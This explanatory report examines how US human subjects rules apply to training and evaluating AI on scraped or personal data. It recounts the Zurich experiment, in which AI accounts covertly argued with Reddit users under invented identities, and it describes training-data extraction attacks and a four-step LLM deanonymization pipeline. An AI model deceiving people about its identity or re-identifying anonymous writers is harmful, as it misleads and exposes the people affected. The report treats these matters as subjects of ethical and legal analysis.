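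A few kinds of information do seem to fit, because the person expected confidentiality but the public can now see the material. A patient's medical history might end up in an open court file, or an angry former partner might post someone's private messages. If hackers stole a hospital's records and put them on an open website, then on a literal reading a funded researcher could train a model on those records, with the patients' names left in, and claim the exemption. Regulators can hardly have wanted this, and a university would probably object, but the exemption's text contains no exception for stolen material.

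In its July version, SACHRP noted an ambiguity in deeming "so-called private information" publicly available. In October, the committee recommended that the secretary consider a more explicit definition of public and private. It argued that people now have to share traditionally private information to take part in ordinary life, so the traditional definitions may no longer match people's expectations.

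For a researcher using ordinary web pages, the ambiguity mostly affects how the study is labeled. Brown and colleagues report that IRBs generally find studies of public data either exempt or not human subjects research. They also report anecdotal evidence that practices vary widely between universities, and they know of no systematic study of how IRBs evaluate scraping.

The second exemption, for data recorded without identifiers, can apply when the data are not public. A program that copies whole posts containing names cannot meet its conditions unless it removes the names before recording anything. SACHRP thought these two exemptions together could cover much AI research. It also thought this left a gap between complying with the rule and protecting people adequately, because combining datasets can undo the anonymity that the second exemption depends on.

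The federal departments are supposed to regularly reexamine what "identifiable" means to keep up with such techniques, but in October 2022 SACHRP described the reexamination as overdue. The departments must also assess which technologies can generate identifiable private information and publish a list of them after public comment.

The rule does not require an IRB to certify either of these two exemptions. Kaushik and colleagues say that an IRB must certify every exemption, but the section they cite gives IRBs authority over exempt research only where limited review is a condition of the exemption, and neither of these has that condition. Any requirement that someone other than the researcher approve an exemption for scraped data comes from the 1995 advice, local policy or a state law such as Maryland's.

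### What a review would involve

Some projects don't qualify for any exemption. Suppose the moderators of a patients-only support group give a funded lab all the group's posts, and the lab keeps members' real names to follow each person's illness over several years. The lab needs IRB approval because the posts are private, identifiable and not publicly available, and no hospital is involved that would bring the project under HIPAA, the medical privacy law.

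SACHRP expected such a review to be light. An IRB would probably treat the project as minimal risk and review it under an expedited category for materials collected solely for non-research purposes. It would also very likely waive consent because asking everyone would be impracticable. The impracticability is less obvious for a support group with 400 members, whom the moderators could email in an afternoon, than for a huge dataset.

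The committee expects a finding of minimal risk because collecting and using data has become a "ubiquitous reality of everyday life". The definition of minimal risk refers to daily life, but if that includes whatever companies already do with people's data, research on those people counts as less risky the more data the companies collect. An IRB could instead decide that daily life does not ordinarily include having a stranger assemble a named, multi-year record of one's illness, and send the project to the full board.

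Of the ordinary criteria for approval, SACHRP thought that fair selection of subjects and protection of privacy would matter most. A reviewer could help protect privacy, for example by requiring the lab to replace names with codes or not to release the trained model. Weighing risks against benefits would protect people less. The importance of the knowledge counts in a project's favor, but SACHRP thought that most IRBs would read the rule against considering long-range effects as preventing them from protecting people from profiling or the reinforcement of existing bias. SACHRP found a similar imbalance in consent forms, which have to describe benefits to the subject "or to others" but risks only to the subject.

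### Splitting a study in two

A researcher can also avoid review by dividing the work. Kaushik and colleagues call this a loophole, meaning that researchers can escape oversight without changing what they do to participants.

Their main example is a set of teams that hired crowdworkers to write material for language tests. The teams trained models on the results and released the datasets with anonymized worker identifiers. They may not have needed review, because they analyzed only the text the workers produced and not information about the workers. Another team later downloaded the datasets to study the workers themselves. It showed that models trained on one group of workers' writing did not generalize to another group's, and it trained models to guess which worker had written a given text. This team had no contact with the workers and no way to identify them, so it may not have needed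 review either. If one team had done both parts, it would have needed review, and an IRB could have considered how the researchers treated the workers. Their treatment can be a serious concern because some projects ask people to provoke a chatbot into unsafe or offensive responses.

Kaushik and colleagues propose adding the word "releases" to the part of the definition that covers interaction with people. With that change, a team that gathers information by interacting with people and plans to publish a dataset about them would need IRB approval first. Later users of the anonymized data would not need approval unless they tried to re-identify someone.

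This would not stop a team that does not share its data from submitting one plan to collect everything but analyze only what comes from the workers, and a second plan to analyze the anonymized remainder. To address this, Kaushik and colleagues suggest that IRBs consider a portfolio of related studies together. They concede that researchers would have to describe their future questions in advance, which is difficult in a field where they often find their questions after collecting the data.

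Scraping does not fit this loophole exactly. Scrapers have no contact with people, so the proposed amendment would not affect them, and obtaining identifiable private information about someone is already enough to make that person a human subject. But dividing the work can have much the same result. Suppose a company not covered by the rule copies posts from a closed patients' group, strips the usernames and releases the text. A funded university then trains a model to infer each writer's diagnosis. If the university cannot readily tell who the writers are, it has no human subjects. If it had copied the posts itself and kept the usernames, it would have needed review. Dividing the work matters much less when the posts are fully public, because a single lab that did everything would probably have been exempt anyway.

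### Medical data and the FDA

Hospital records are private and usually identifiable, but a hospital that trains a model on them may be exempt from the Common Rule, which has an exemption for health information whose use HIPAA already regulates. As the Congressional Research Service explains, HIPAA generally forbids a hospital to use identifiable records for research without the patient's authorization, unless an IRB or a similar privacy board waives that requirement. A hospital researcher who is exempt from the Common Rule can therefore still need an IRB's permission under HIPAA.

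The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own rules, which do not depend on federal funding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) describes them for its researchers on a page titled *Research Involving Super Intelligence*. The title uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, following an executive order that tells federal agencies to use that term. Unlike the Common Rule, FDA regulations do not distinguish between identifiable and de-identified data. NIH gives the example of a researcher who uses machine learning to find people who might develop a disease. That project needs IRB review even if all the data are de-identified, and even while the researcher is still training the model.

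FDA rules matter only if the software might be a medical device, which means roughly that its makers intend it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Billing software is not a device, and neither is an app that encourages exercise without mentioning any illness. Some software that advises doctors is also excluded, but only if it does not analyze medical images and the doctor can independently check the basis for its advice. A general chatbot is usually not a device. The start-up from the first section, which trains a chatbot on patients' forum posts, might need IRB review if it intended the chatbot to diagnose Crohn's disease, even though it has no federal money and no usernames in its data.

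The FDA's approach weakens one possible objection to IRB review of AI training, which is that an IRB has nothing to examine once names are removed. In September 2022, officials proposed bringing the FDA's rules closer to the Common Rule, but the FDA had not finalized the change by April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Four cases

The table applies the tests to four projects and adds a change in the facts that could alter each result.

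| Project | Does the Common Rule bind the work? | Are there human subjects? | Likely result | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A federally funded university lab scrapes faces from open websites | Yes | Perhaps not, since the photos may not be private | Exempt as publicly available, or not human subjects research | The photos come from closed accounts and the lab keeps the names |
| A funded lab downloads a released dataset without names | Yes, if it involves human subjects | No, if the lab cannot readily identify anyone | Not human subjects research | The lab tries to work out who the people are |
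| A company pretrains a model on a web crawl with its own money | No | The question does not arise under federal law | No review | The company works in Maryland, though public data would still be exempt |
| A federally funded hospital project trains a diagnostic model on patients' records | Yes | Yes, if the records are identifiable | Exempt from the Common Rule if HIPAA applies, but HIPAA and probably FDA requirements remain | The model only schedules appointments, so FDA rules do not apply |

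In the second project, the lab's later choices can change whether the rule applies. A researcher who "generates" identifiable private information has a human subject under the rule, so matching the nameless posts to public profiles may turn work outside the rule into research that needs review. If the dataset had arrived with names attached, the lab would be in roughly the same position as the one scraping faces and would have to show that the information was public.

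### Federal action since 2022

In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service asked policymakers whether the Common Rule should apply to secondary research that develops AI, but the question covered only identifiable private information. If the answer were yes, lawmakers would still have to decide what to do about personal information that is already public and about companies that take no federal money.

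Federal officials do not appear to have answered the question since. OHRP's *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024) documents a workshop the office had already held on research with AI, but the workshop was not guidance. NIH's page, still online in November 2026, explains when the agency's researchers need review under the existing definitions but does not discuss scraping.

The revision HHS is preparing could affect AI research even if it doesn't mention AI. The *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026) from APLU, an association of public universities, lists an HHS rule on exemptions and IRB oversight at the proposal stage. HHS says the wider exemptions are for "certain low-risk research activities". If HHS shares SACHRP's view that AI research on existing data is generally minimal risk, the revision could exempt some of the few AI projects that now need review.

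## Is evaluating a model on personal data any different from training on it?

The Common Rule applies the same definitions to evaluation as to training, and SACHRP thought that developing a model and validating it raise much the same concerns. Scoring a model on stored posts or photographs uses personal data much as training does, but other evaluations can more easily turn people into human subjects. Using a model to infer someone's age or illness can produce information that nobody had before, and testing a model in conversations with people makes them human subjects even if everything they write is public.

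### Stored posts and photographs

OpenAI built a persuasion test from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with about four million members. Users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. According to OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, a 2025 report on one model's abilities and risks, the company collected existing posts and persuasive human replies, then had models write their own replies. The models did not debate the posters live. Human evaluators rated the human and AI replies from 1 to 5. From 3,000 ratings, OpenAI estimated that a reply from o3-mini or either of two other models had an 80 to 90 percent chance of beating a randomly chosen human one.

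OpenAI pays for its own research, so the Common Rule does not bind it. If a federally funded lab ran the same test, the posters whose arguments it copied would probably not be human subjects, or the work would be exempt, because anyone can read the forum. The people it recruited to judge the arguments might have a better claim to protection. In another test in the same document, OpenAI asked people which of two political messages they found more persuasive, and called those people "human subjects". Their answers describe their own reactions, so a funded lab would be collecting information about them through direct contact.

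The face recognition tests at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) are a harder case. NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, which follows the Common Rule, and many of its test photographs were never public. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) lists child exploitation images, visa images and mugshots among its datasets. Os Keyes, Nikki Stevens and Jacqueline Wernimont criticized these sources in *Slate* in March 2019. According to Biometric Update's *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include images of vulnerable individuals*, they drew on public documents and freedom of information requests, and objected that agencies had collected the images without consent. A passage quoted in *Well this is Bleeping Creepy* (2019), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, says the tests also used photographs of travelers boarding aircraft and of arrested people who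 had since died.

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) reports that the agency's Research Protections Office reviewed the test protocol and determined that it was not human subjects research under the Common Rule. NIST (2021) repeats the determination for tests that search for one face among many. Neither gives a reason, but earlier paperwork suggests one. Ngan (2016), a NIST computer scientist, described a project using "coded" face and tattoo images from the Michigan State Police. "Coded" normally means that someone has replaced names with codes, in which case NIST's staff could not readily tell whose pictures they had. In the same year, Romine (2016), in *Determination for ITL Project #ITL-16-0018*, told Ngan that another project, on tattoo images from outside NIST, was not human subjects research. The office had considered a data transfer agreement with Tennessee's corrections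 department.

If that is the reason, the result depends entirely on the word "identifiable", since a visa photograph is plainly private. Calling faces unidentifiable in a test of face recognition is legally defensible, because the software only judges whether two photographs show the same person, and naming that person also requires a set of photographs with names attached. But this reasoning does not address the critics' concerns about consent and the use of vulnerable people's pictures, and it treats a coded photograph of an abused child the same as a coded passport photo.

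NIST still runs the tests. According to its *Face Technology Evaluations*, it has split them into one program for identifying people and another for analyzing images, and has kept the existing procedures for participating developers.

### Facts that people never posted

The 2017 revision added the word "generates" to the definition of a human subject. SACHRP understood this as a response to the risk that combining datasets will identify people. It also observed that AI often aims to infer things people have not disclosed, and wondered whether researchers could create "virtual subjects" and study them without following the rule.

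Suppose a funded lab collects the public posts of Jo, the forum user from the first section, and asks a model whether she is depressed. Jo has never written about depression. The model's answer might be private information even though her posts are not.

A guess about Jo's mental health probably counts as private information, though the definition does not settle the question. The definition mentions two kinds of private information, and the guess fits neither, because it is not unobserved behavior or something she provided to anyone. However, the definition only "includes" those kinds, which leaves room for others, and a guess about a diagnosis is close to the regulators' example of a medical record. A wrong guess may also count, since the rule does not require information to be true and a false label of mental illness can do harm.

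The guess must also be identifiable. A username alone may not identify someone, but a username with an inferred home town, age and employer could, depending on how accurate such inferences are.

If Jo is a human subject, the exemption for public data does not clearly help the lab, because her posts are publicly available but the new information is not. The lab could keep only overall accuracy scores and try the exemption for data recorded without identifiers. That exemption might cover a test of guessing people's ages, but it could not cover a test in which the model has to name an anonymous writer, because its conditions rule out re-identifying subjects.

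Whether an evaluation generates private information depends largely on where the right answers come from. If Jo has stated her diagnosis in a post, the lab can delete that sentence and test whether the model can infer the diagnosis from the rest. A correct answer only repeats what she published, so it is hard to say that the lab has generated private information. If she has never disclosed the diagnosis, the lab has no answer to check against unless it asks or investigates her. Many inference benchmarks may therefore fall outside the "generates" clause, while using a model to profile particular people for another purpose is much more likely to fall under it.

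### The Zurich experiment

Researchers linked to the University of Zurich profiled people in this way on r/ChangeMyView. From November 2024 to March 2025, they used AI accounts to post replies arguing with these people, without telling anyone. Earlier persuasion studies had mostly used paid participants who knew researchers were observing them, and the team wanted to see what would happen in an ordinary conversation.

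*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's unsigned summary, describes three randomly assigned conditions. In the generic condition, models received only the post they were answering. In the personalized condition, another model first used up to 100 of the poster's past posts and comments to infer the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In the "community aligned" condition, the team used a model it had fine-tuned on earlier replies that had won deltas, so this condition also involved training on members' writing. For each post, the software drafted sixteen replies, used a model to choose one, and published it after a delay, typically about fifteen minutes. The researchers wrote that one of them reviewed every comment for harmful content.

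They commented on 1,061 posts but discarded those that were later deleted, which left 478.

| Source of the reply | Share of replies that won a delta |
|---|---|
| Personalized AI | 18% |
| Generic AI | 17% |
| Community-aligned AI | 9% |
| Human members | 3% |

The difference between the personalized and generic replies is well within the margin of error, so personalization, the most intrusive step, brought no clear gain. The comparison with human members is also shaky. *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, by University of Melbourne scholars in Pursuit, criticized the lack of controls for other bots, trolls and deleted posts. More than half the posts dropped out, and the results could be misleading if people who disliked a reply were more likely to delete their post.

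The university's ethics committee had considered the plan in April 2024. A university spokeswoman told the *Washington Post* (Ho, 2025) that the study was one of four in a project on whether AI could "reduce polarization in value-based political discourse". The committee thought this study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and follow the platform's rules fully, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university said this advice was not legally binding. The researchers nevertheless described the study as approved and cited an approval number.

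The researchers did not follow the advice. The forum bans undisclosed AI content, and nobody told the participants. In *META*, their announcement of the experiment, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) wrote that the committee had authorized arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalized and fine-tuned arguments without consulting it again. The researchers also falsely told the profiling model that users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", and instructed it not to worry about ethics or privacy.

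The AI accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, later analyzed 1,532 of the bots' comments and found that 43 percent included a claim to some personal, professional or social identity.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university and informed members on April 26. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert of Cornell worried that the forum might not work if members could no longer trust that they were arguing with people. Reddit banned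 the accounts and said it was preparing legal demands.

The researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that people on the forum ask for arguments against their views. The last point has some force, but members had asked one another for arguments and had not asked anyone to profile them or invent a history of sexual abuse.

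The university had given the principal investigator a formal warning but at first defended publication, telling the moderators that the project had yielded important insights and that its risks were minimal. As criticism grew, the researchers apologized, decided not to publish, and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The committee promised stricter review and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments. It remained unclear who was responsible. In Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university said that responsibility lay with the researchers because the lead researcher had started the study only after leaving in September 2024. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling but had not yet opened a formal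 investigation.

The Common Rule does not generally govern Swiss research, but its definition of a human subject is easy to apply here. If researchers get information through contact with someone, that person can be a human subject even when the information is not private or identifiable. The team communicated with the posters, recorded whether they changed their minds, and analyzed the results, so the posters were human subjects. The obvious exemption does not fit either. It covers brief, harmless behavioral interventions with adults who agree in advance, and it allows deception only if those adults have agreed to be misled.

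A US board could still have allowed the study if it had found the risk minimal and waived consent. The university's view of the risks suggests that some boards might have done so. But the board's conditions would have been binding, and the researchers would have needed its permission before they started personalizing the arguments.

### Persuasion tests in 2026

Later studies have tested persuasion on people who agreed to take part. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which participants argued with either a person or an AI without knowing which. An Oxford ethics committee and a review board at the UK AI Security Institute approved the work. Participants in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned them that what they read might be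 inaccurate. If the AI had tried to convince them of a conspiracy theory, they received a correction before they left. MIT's committee deemed the studies exempt.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla et al., 2026) is the closest counterpart to Zurich. It randomly assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbot conditions. In one, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Participants had given general consent, and Yale and Columbia deemed the study exempt. If the universities used the exemption for "brief" interventions, they interpreted "brief" generously. Over eight weeks, the covert arguments shifted opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. The study undermines the claim that researchers can test covert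 persuasion only on people who have not consented to anything. However, it does not exactly reproduce the Zurich setting, because its participants knew they were in a study.

Researchers do not always describe such work consistently. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports a study that obtained consent from participants and debriefed them, but did not go to a review board because it involved "only questionnaire-based data collection". Under the US definition, giving someone a questionnaire is an interaction, so the study would have involved human subjects, though it might have been exempt.

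### Whether evaluation deserves more scrutiny than training

Evaluation is more clearly research than training is. A company can call a training run product development, but a test is meant to produce a finding about how a model will perform on new cases. However, NIH classifies a test of an algorithm's accuracy as research about the AI itself, which may or may not also involve human subjects.

The better argument for stricter treatment is that test sets are small. A reviewer could read all 478 posts from the Zurich analysis in a few days, and a researcher could write to the people who posted them, so researchers would find it harder to argue that asking for consent is impracticable. A small set can also expose people more than a web crawl. If Jo's post becomes a test item, evaluators may study it closely and researchers may print it in a paper as an example.

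Evaluation usually involves fewer people than training, and it produces a score, which cannot repeat anyone's words as a trained model might. Evaluation can also protect people. NIST tested how nearly 200 face recognition algorithms performed across demographic groups, which required photographs of people from those groups. If testing needed approval and training did not, some developers would presumably test less.

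Evaluation leaves nothing lasting behind only if the test set stays private. According to Beautiful Public Data's *Special Database 18*, NIST maintained a dataset of mugshots of 1,573 people, including 175 minors, for decades until a journalist asked about it. Developers used the photographs for training as well as testing. The Zurich researchers promised to stop using their data, but some of it remained available because Reddit let the moderators release the bots' comments. Jaidka and Ahmed published an annotated version and called their study exempt from review because the comments were "non-human" and identified nobody. That is mostly reasonable, but the bots were replying to real people, and some of the comments referred to those people's traits.

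The moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to give researchers data but would not accept anyone "actively manipulating members", and they cited OpenAI's test on a downloaded copy of the forum as the more ethical design. Contact with members is a good reason for stricter review, but people may still object to research that leaves them alone. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a paper based on Reddit data whose authors had obtained ethical approval but retracted it after complaints, apologizing for the distress they had caused the community.

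Whether stored data is used for training or testing is a weak reason to apply different rules, since one dataset can serve both purposes. The dataset's size, its sensitivity and whether anyone plans to release it matter more. A lab that copies 500 posts from a support group can reasonably be expected to read them and ask the moderators first, whether it wants the posts for fine-tuning or for a benchmark.

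## Can people be identified in scraped datasets and trained models?

People can often be identified in scraped datasets and trained models. Scraped datasets contain names, faces and identity documents that automatic filters missed, and language models can now be used to identify who wrote some anonymous posts. Getting a particular person's data out of a trained model is harder, because models reproduce only some of their training data word for word. This matters for the exemptions because, under the Common Rule, a lab that cannot readily identify the people in its data has no human subjects.

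### An audit of a scraped dataset

*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson et al., 2025) audits DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images. Its curators built it from links that Common Crawl collected between 2014 and 2022, and released it in April 2023. They released a table of image addresses and captions, with a program that fetches the images, so everyone who uses the dataset scrapes the web again. People had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times when the auditors checked. The curators meant CommonPool for academic research, but its license allows commercial use. Companies seldom disclose their training data, so it is unclear which commercial models were trained on it.

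The auditors could not inspect all 12.8 billion images in the dataset, so in April 2025 they downloaded a random 0.1 percent, or 12.8 million samples. They extracted the text inside the images with character recognition software, then ran a Microsoft tool called Presidio on that text and the captions to flag possible personal information. They also searched for keywords. Presidio made many mistakes, such as flagging random digits as account numbers, so the auditors checked flagged samples by hand and counted only those they could confirm.

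The auditors found credit cards, driver's licenses, passports, Social Security numbers and birth certificates. One picture showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, with a caption giving the child's full name and condition. In 142 samples, a full name appeared with the person's religion, race, ethnicity or sexual orientation, though some of these people were celebrities and others had probably given the information to a news outlet. Many photographs also contained camera metadata. The auditors rechecked 5,000 of the images with location tags and found precise coordinates in 28.6 percent of them.

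The auditors used the sample to estimate how many résumés were in the whole dataset. A keyword search found 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded and 805 were legible and not obviously fake. The auditors then looked for the people online, accepting a match only if at least three details, such as job title, city and graduation year, agreed with a LinkedIn profile or another public page. That left 168 résumés, which they multiplied by 1,000 to get 168,000 for the full dataset, with a range of 136,000 to 200,000 to allow for sampling error. The true number is probably higher, since the search missed some résumés and not everyone has a public profile. Some of the documents disclosed a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the person's children.

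CommonPool's main privacy protection is a program that blurs faces by default. To test it, the auditors ran Amazon's face detector on 100,000 random images and examined the 1,445 in which it found a face and CommonPool's detector found none. Of these, 854 showed real human faces, which implies 100 to 119 million such images in the full dataset. Most of the missed faces were smaller than 400 square pixels (about 20 by 20) and hard to recognize, which makes that number less alarming. CommonPool's detector flagged about 25,000 of the 100,000 images, so it caught most faces. But blurring does little to protect someone whose name is in the caption, and users can switch it off. The released table also lists where each detected face is in its image, which would help anyone who wanted to extract the faces.

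Hong and colleagues advise IRBs to re-evaluate scraped datasets they have approved and to re-examine how they grant exemptions. Re-evaluation would change little for many datasets, because finding names in them does not undo the exemption for publicly available data. The auditors' own IRB decided that the audit was not human subjects research because the data came from the web, and it applied that decision even to looking up people's résumés online.

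The advice matters more if a board relied on an assurance that the data identified nobody, or if the material was never properly public. It can be impossible to establish afterwards whether material was public. One website that supplied about 0.4 percent of CommonPool now requires a login, and the auditors could not tell whether it already did when the curators scraped it. By April 2025, 21.4 percent of the image links in the sample no longer worked, although the captions remain in the table. In about a fifth of those cases, the site had refused permission.

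### What models memorize

Personal information in a dataset does not always come out of a model trained on it, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. A large language model (LLM) mostly learns general patterns in training, but for some passages it learns to give the exact wording a very high probability. Researchers call this memorization, and they call it extraction when someone gets the model to output the passage. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), models memorize only some of their training data.

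*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes the standard test, which uses a known training passage of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens and counts a success if it produces the next 50 exactly. Success depends heavily on the probability the model assigns to each correct token, because these probabilities multiply. If each is 0.99, the chance of getting all 50 is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 61 percent. At 0.9, the chance is about 0.5 percent, so a tester would need around 200 tries on average. At 0.5, it is effectively zero. An attacker who can afford many queries may therefore extract text that a single attempt would miss.

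*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that early attackers extracted hundreds of verbatim passages, some rare and sensitive, from a model they could only send prompts to. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted gigabytes of training data from various models and found that simple, repetitive prompts could make ChatGPT depart from its usual behavior and output memorized text, including personal information. More recently, researchers have reconstructed some copyrighted books almost completely from models whose weights anyone can download. Image models can also reproduce their training data. Hong and colleagues cite experiments in which Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen, when given captions from the training data, produced pictures nearly identical to the originals.

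A famous book is an extreme case, however, since passages from it probably appear on many websites. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) summarizes earlier findings that memorization increases with model size, the number of times a passage appears in the training data, and the length of the prompt. Jo's forum post about her Crohn's disease might appear only once, so a model is much less likely to have memorized it than a chapter of a bestseller. The standard test also requires someone to already have the first half of her post, and that person could probably find the rest with a search engine unless she had deleted it. But some attacks don't require any of the original text. In some of the early work, researchers had a model generate large amounts of text and then picked out the passages it seemed to have memorized.

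Extraction tests can overstate or understate what a model has memorized. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) cautions that a capable model will copy text from its prompt whether or not it saw that text in training, so testers can mistake copying for memorization. It recommends running the same test on similar passages that were not in the training data and comparing the results. Tests that require an exact match can miss memorized text. If a model repeats Jo's post with one word changed, the test records no match, even though the model has disclosed her illness.

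Developers can reduce the risk before training. Removing duplicates should help because repetition increases memorization, and a model cannot memorize a phone number that a filter has deleted. Neither method eliminates the risk. CommonPool's curators removed duplicate links, but the auditors found that 20 of the 168 résumés were duplicated across image-hosting sites. Hong and colleagues also cite evidence that removing some personal information can lead a model to memorize more of what remains. Cleaned data are still safer than uncleaned data, but developers have reason to test a model even after cleaning its data.

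### Working out who wrote a post

Someone can be identifiable from their writing even if no model has memorized it. In 2023, Staab and colleagues showed that LLMs could infer people's location, occupation and income from text with high accuracy. These inferences give a profile of the writer but no name. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could also identify the writer.

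Researchers selected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they already knew because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model summarized each user's posts and removed names, usernames and links. The researchers gave each summary to an AI agent that could search the web and asked it to identify the person. The agent identified 226 of the 338 correctly, named the wrong person in 25 cases, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might need hours.

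The attack found 67 percent of the people who could be found (its recall), and 90 percent of the answers it gave were right (its precision).

The researchers also tried the agent on partly redacted interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published. From the 125 scientists interviewed, they chose 33 who had discussed their past research. The agent named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct but could not fully verify them. The test is small, but unlike the Hacker News users, who had linked their accounts to their identities, these scientists had not linked their interviews to theirs.

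For larger tests, Lermen and colleagues built a process with four steps:

1. A model extracts revealing details from each person's posts, such as jobs, interests and places.
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, arranged so that similar people have similar lists, and retrieves the closest candidates.
3. A more capable model compares the shortlisted candidates and picks one or none.
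4. The system scores its confidence in the match and gives an answer only if the score is high enough.

Researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. They found 45 percent of the accounts, and 99 percent of the matches they made were correct. An older matching method, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1 percent.

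Other tasks were much harder. In one test, the researchers split the activity of 9,781 Reddit users between a general movie forum and five specialized ones, then tried to match the halves using only what people had written about films. At 99 percent precision, they matched 2.8 percent. At 90 percent precision, recall rose from 3 percent for users who had mentioned only one film in both halves to 48 percent for those who had mentioned at least ten.

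### What the percentages mean for 10,000 accounts

Suppose someone tries to identify the owners of 10,000 pseudonymous accounts, all of whom are on the attacker's list of candidates. With 45 percent recall, the attacker correctly identifies 4,500 people. With 99 percent precision, those correct answers are 99 percent of all the answers given, so the attacker gives 4,500 ÷ 0.99, or about 4,545 answers, of which about 45 are wrong. The attacker gives no answer for the other 5,455 or so accounts.

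In practice, many account owners will not be on the list, and recall does not count them. Any name the attack gives for one of their accounts is wrong. The table assumes that the attack gives a name for 1 percent of these accounts and otherwise performs as before.

| Accounts whose owner is on the list | Correct identifications | Wrong identifications | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,500 | 45 | 99% |
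| 2,000 | 900 | 89 | 91% |
| 100 | 45 | 99 | 31% |

In the last row, most of the people the attack names did not write the posts. This can harm them too, for example if an employer believes they wrote about a mental illness. An attacker can avoid many of these errors by accepting only the matches it is more confident in. In another test, on Reddit histories split by date, Lermen and colleagues calculated that an attack could keep 90 percent precision even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. It would then find about 9 percent of the people who had a match. If there were 10,000 accounts and only one had a match, the attack would have roughly a one in eleven chance of finding that person.

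Running the web-searching agent on all 10,000 accounts would cost $10,000 to $40,000, which is a lot for a curious individual but affordable for a company or a funded lab. Running it on a single account would cost a few dollars.

### Whether these identities are "readily ascertained"

The Common Rule's definition of "identifiable" uses the word "readily" but sets no threshold for time, money or accuracy. Identifying someone in minutes for up to $4 seems to count as "readily" in the ordinary sense. Lermen and colleagues did not release their agent or prompts, but they used commercial models and think moderately well-funded attackers could do the same.

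There are good reasons to doubt that all text is now identifiable. Lermen and colleagues concede that their test accounts were probably easier to identify than average, because people who link to their LinkedIn pages are not trying to hide. They also cite a study by Nyffenegger and colleagues in which even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymized court decisions. A university could also argue that "readily" refers to what a researcher would notice during normal work, without investigating anyone. That reading suits a table of ages and test results, but it is less convincing for Jo's post, which names her town and her hospital. The rule's wording also concerns what an investigator could find out, regardless of intent.

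Data can be identifiable even if most attempts to identify people in it fail, because the definition of identifiable information applies to each person separately. If a lab could readily identify 3 percent of the writers in a collection of 10,000, it would hold identifiable information about 300 people. It might not know which 300 without trying to identify them, but the exemption for data recorded without identifiers forbids re-identifying subjects. A review board could ask for a test on volunteers' accounts instead, though volunteers may be easier or harder to identify than everyone else.

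These findings change little in law for posts that anyone can read. They matter for private text with the names removed, such as posts from a closed patients' group that a company gave to a funded university without the usernames. If the posts still describe people's jobs, towns and illnesses, removing usernames is no longer good evidence that the university cannot readily tell who wrote them.

A lab that downloads a trained model may receive private records that the model has memorized and can reproduce, though no file contains them as readable text. The rule does not specify whether this counts as obtaining identifiable private information. The case that it does is strongest if someone has already shown how to extract a particular record.

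### The duty to re-examine identifiability

The 2017 revision requires federal departments to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" within one year and at least every four years after that. According to the text in ULM's *45 CFR 46 Subpart A*, a university's comparison of the old and new rules, the departments can change their interpretation through guidance, so they would not have to amend the definition. Guidance could help institutions such as UAMS, a medical university in Arkansas, which tells its researchers that its IRB "and just about everybody else really" struggles with the concept.

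Even counting from January 2019, when institutions had to start following the revised rule, the first re-examination was due by January 2020 and another by January 2024. SACHRP's *Considerations for IRB Review of Research Involving Artificial Intelligence* (July 2022) urged the health secretary to follow through on the commitment, and in October the committee called the re-examination overdue. SACHRP thought the existing concept of identifiability suited a time when researchers analyzed each dataset in isolation. Better technical protections exist, but they are complex and often make data less useful, so the committee doubted that researchers would adopt them unless regulators interpreted the rule to require it.

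The departments do not appear to have published a re-examination by December 2026. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service listed the adequacy of the definition as an open issue and described the duty to re-examine it without mentioning a result. The government also has fewer people to do the work. It terminated SACHRP in 2025 and, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen, reduced OHRP to about 10 staff, compared with about 40 at full strength.

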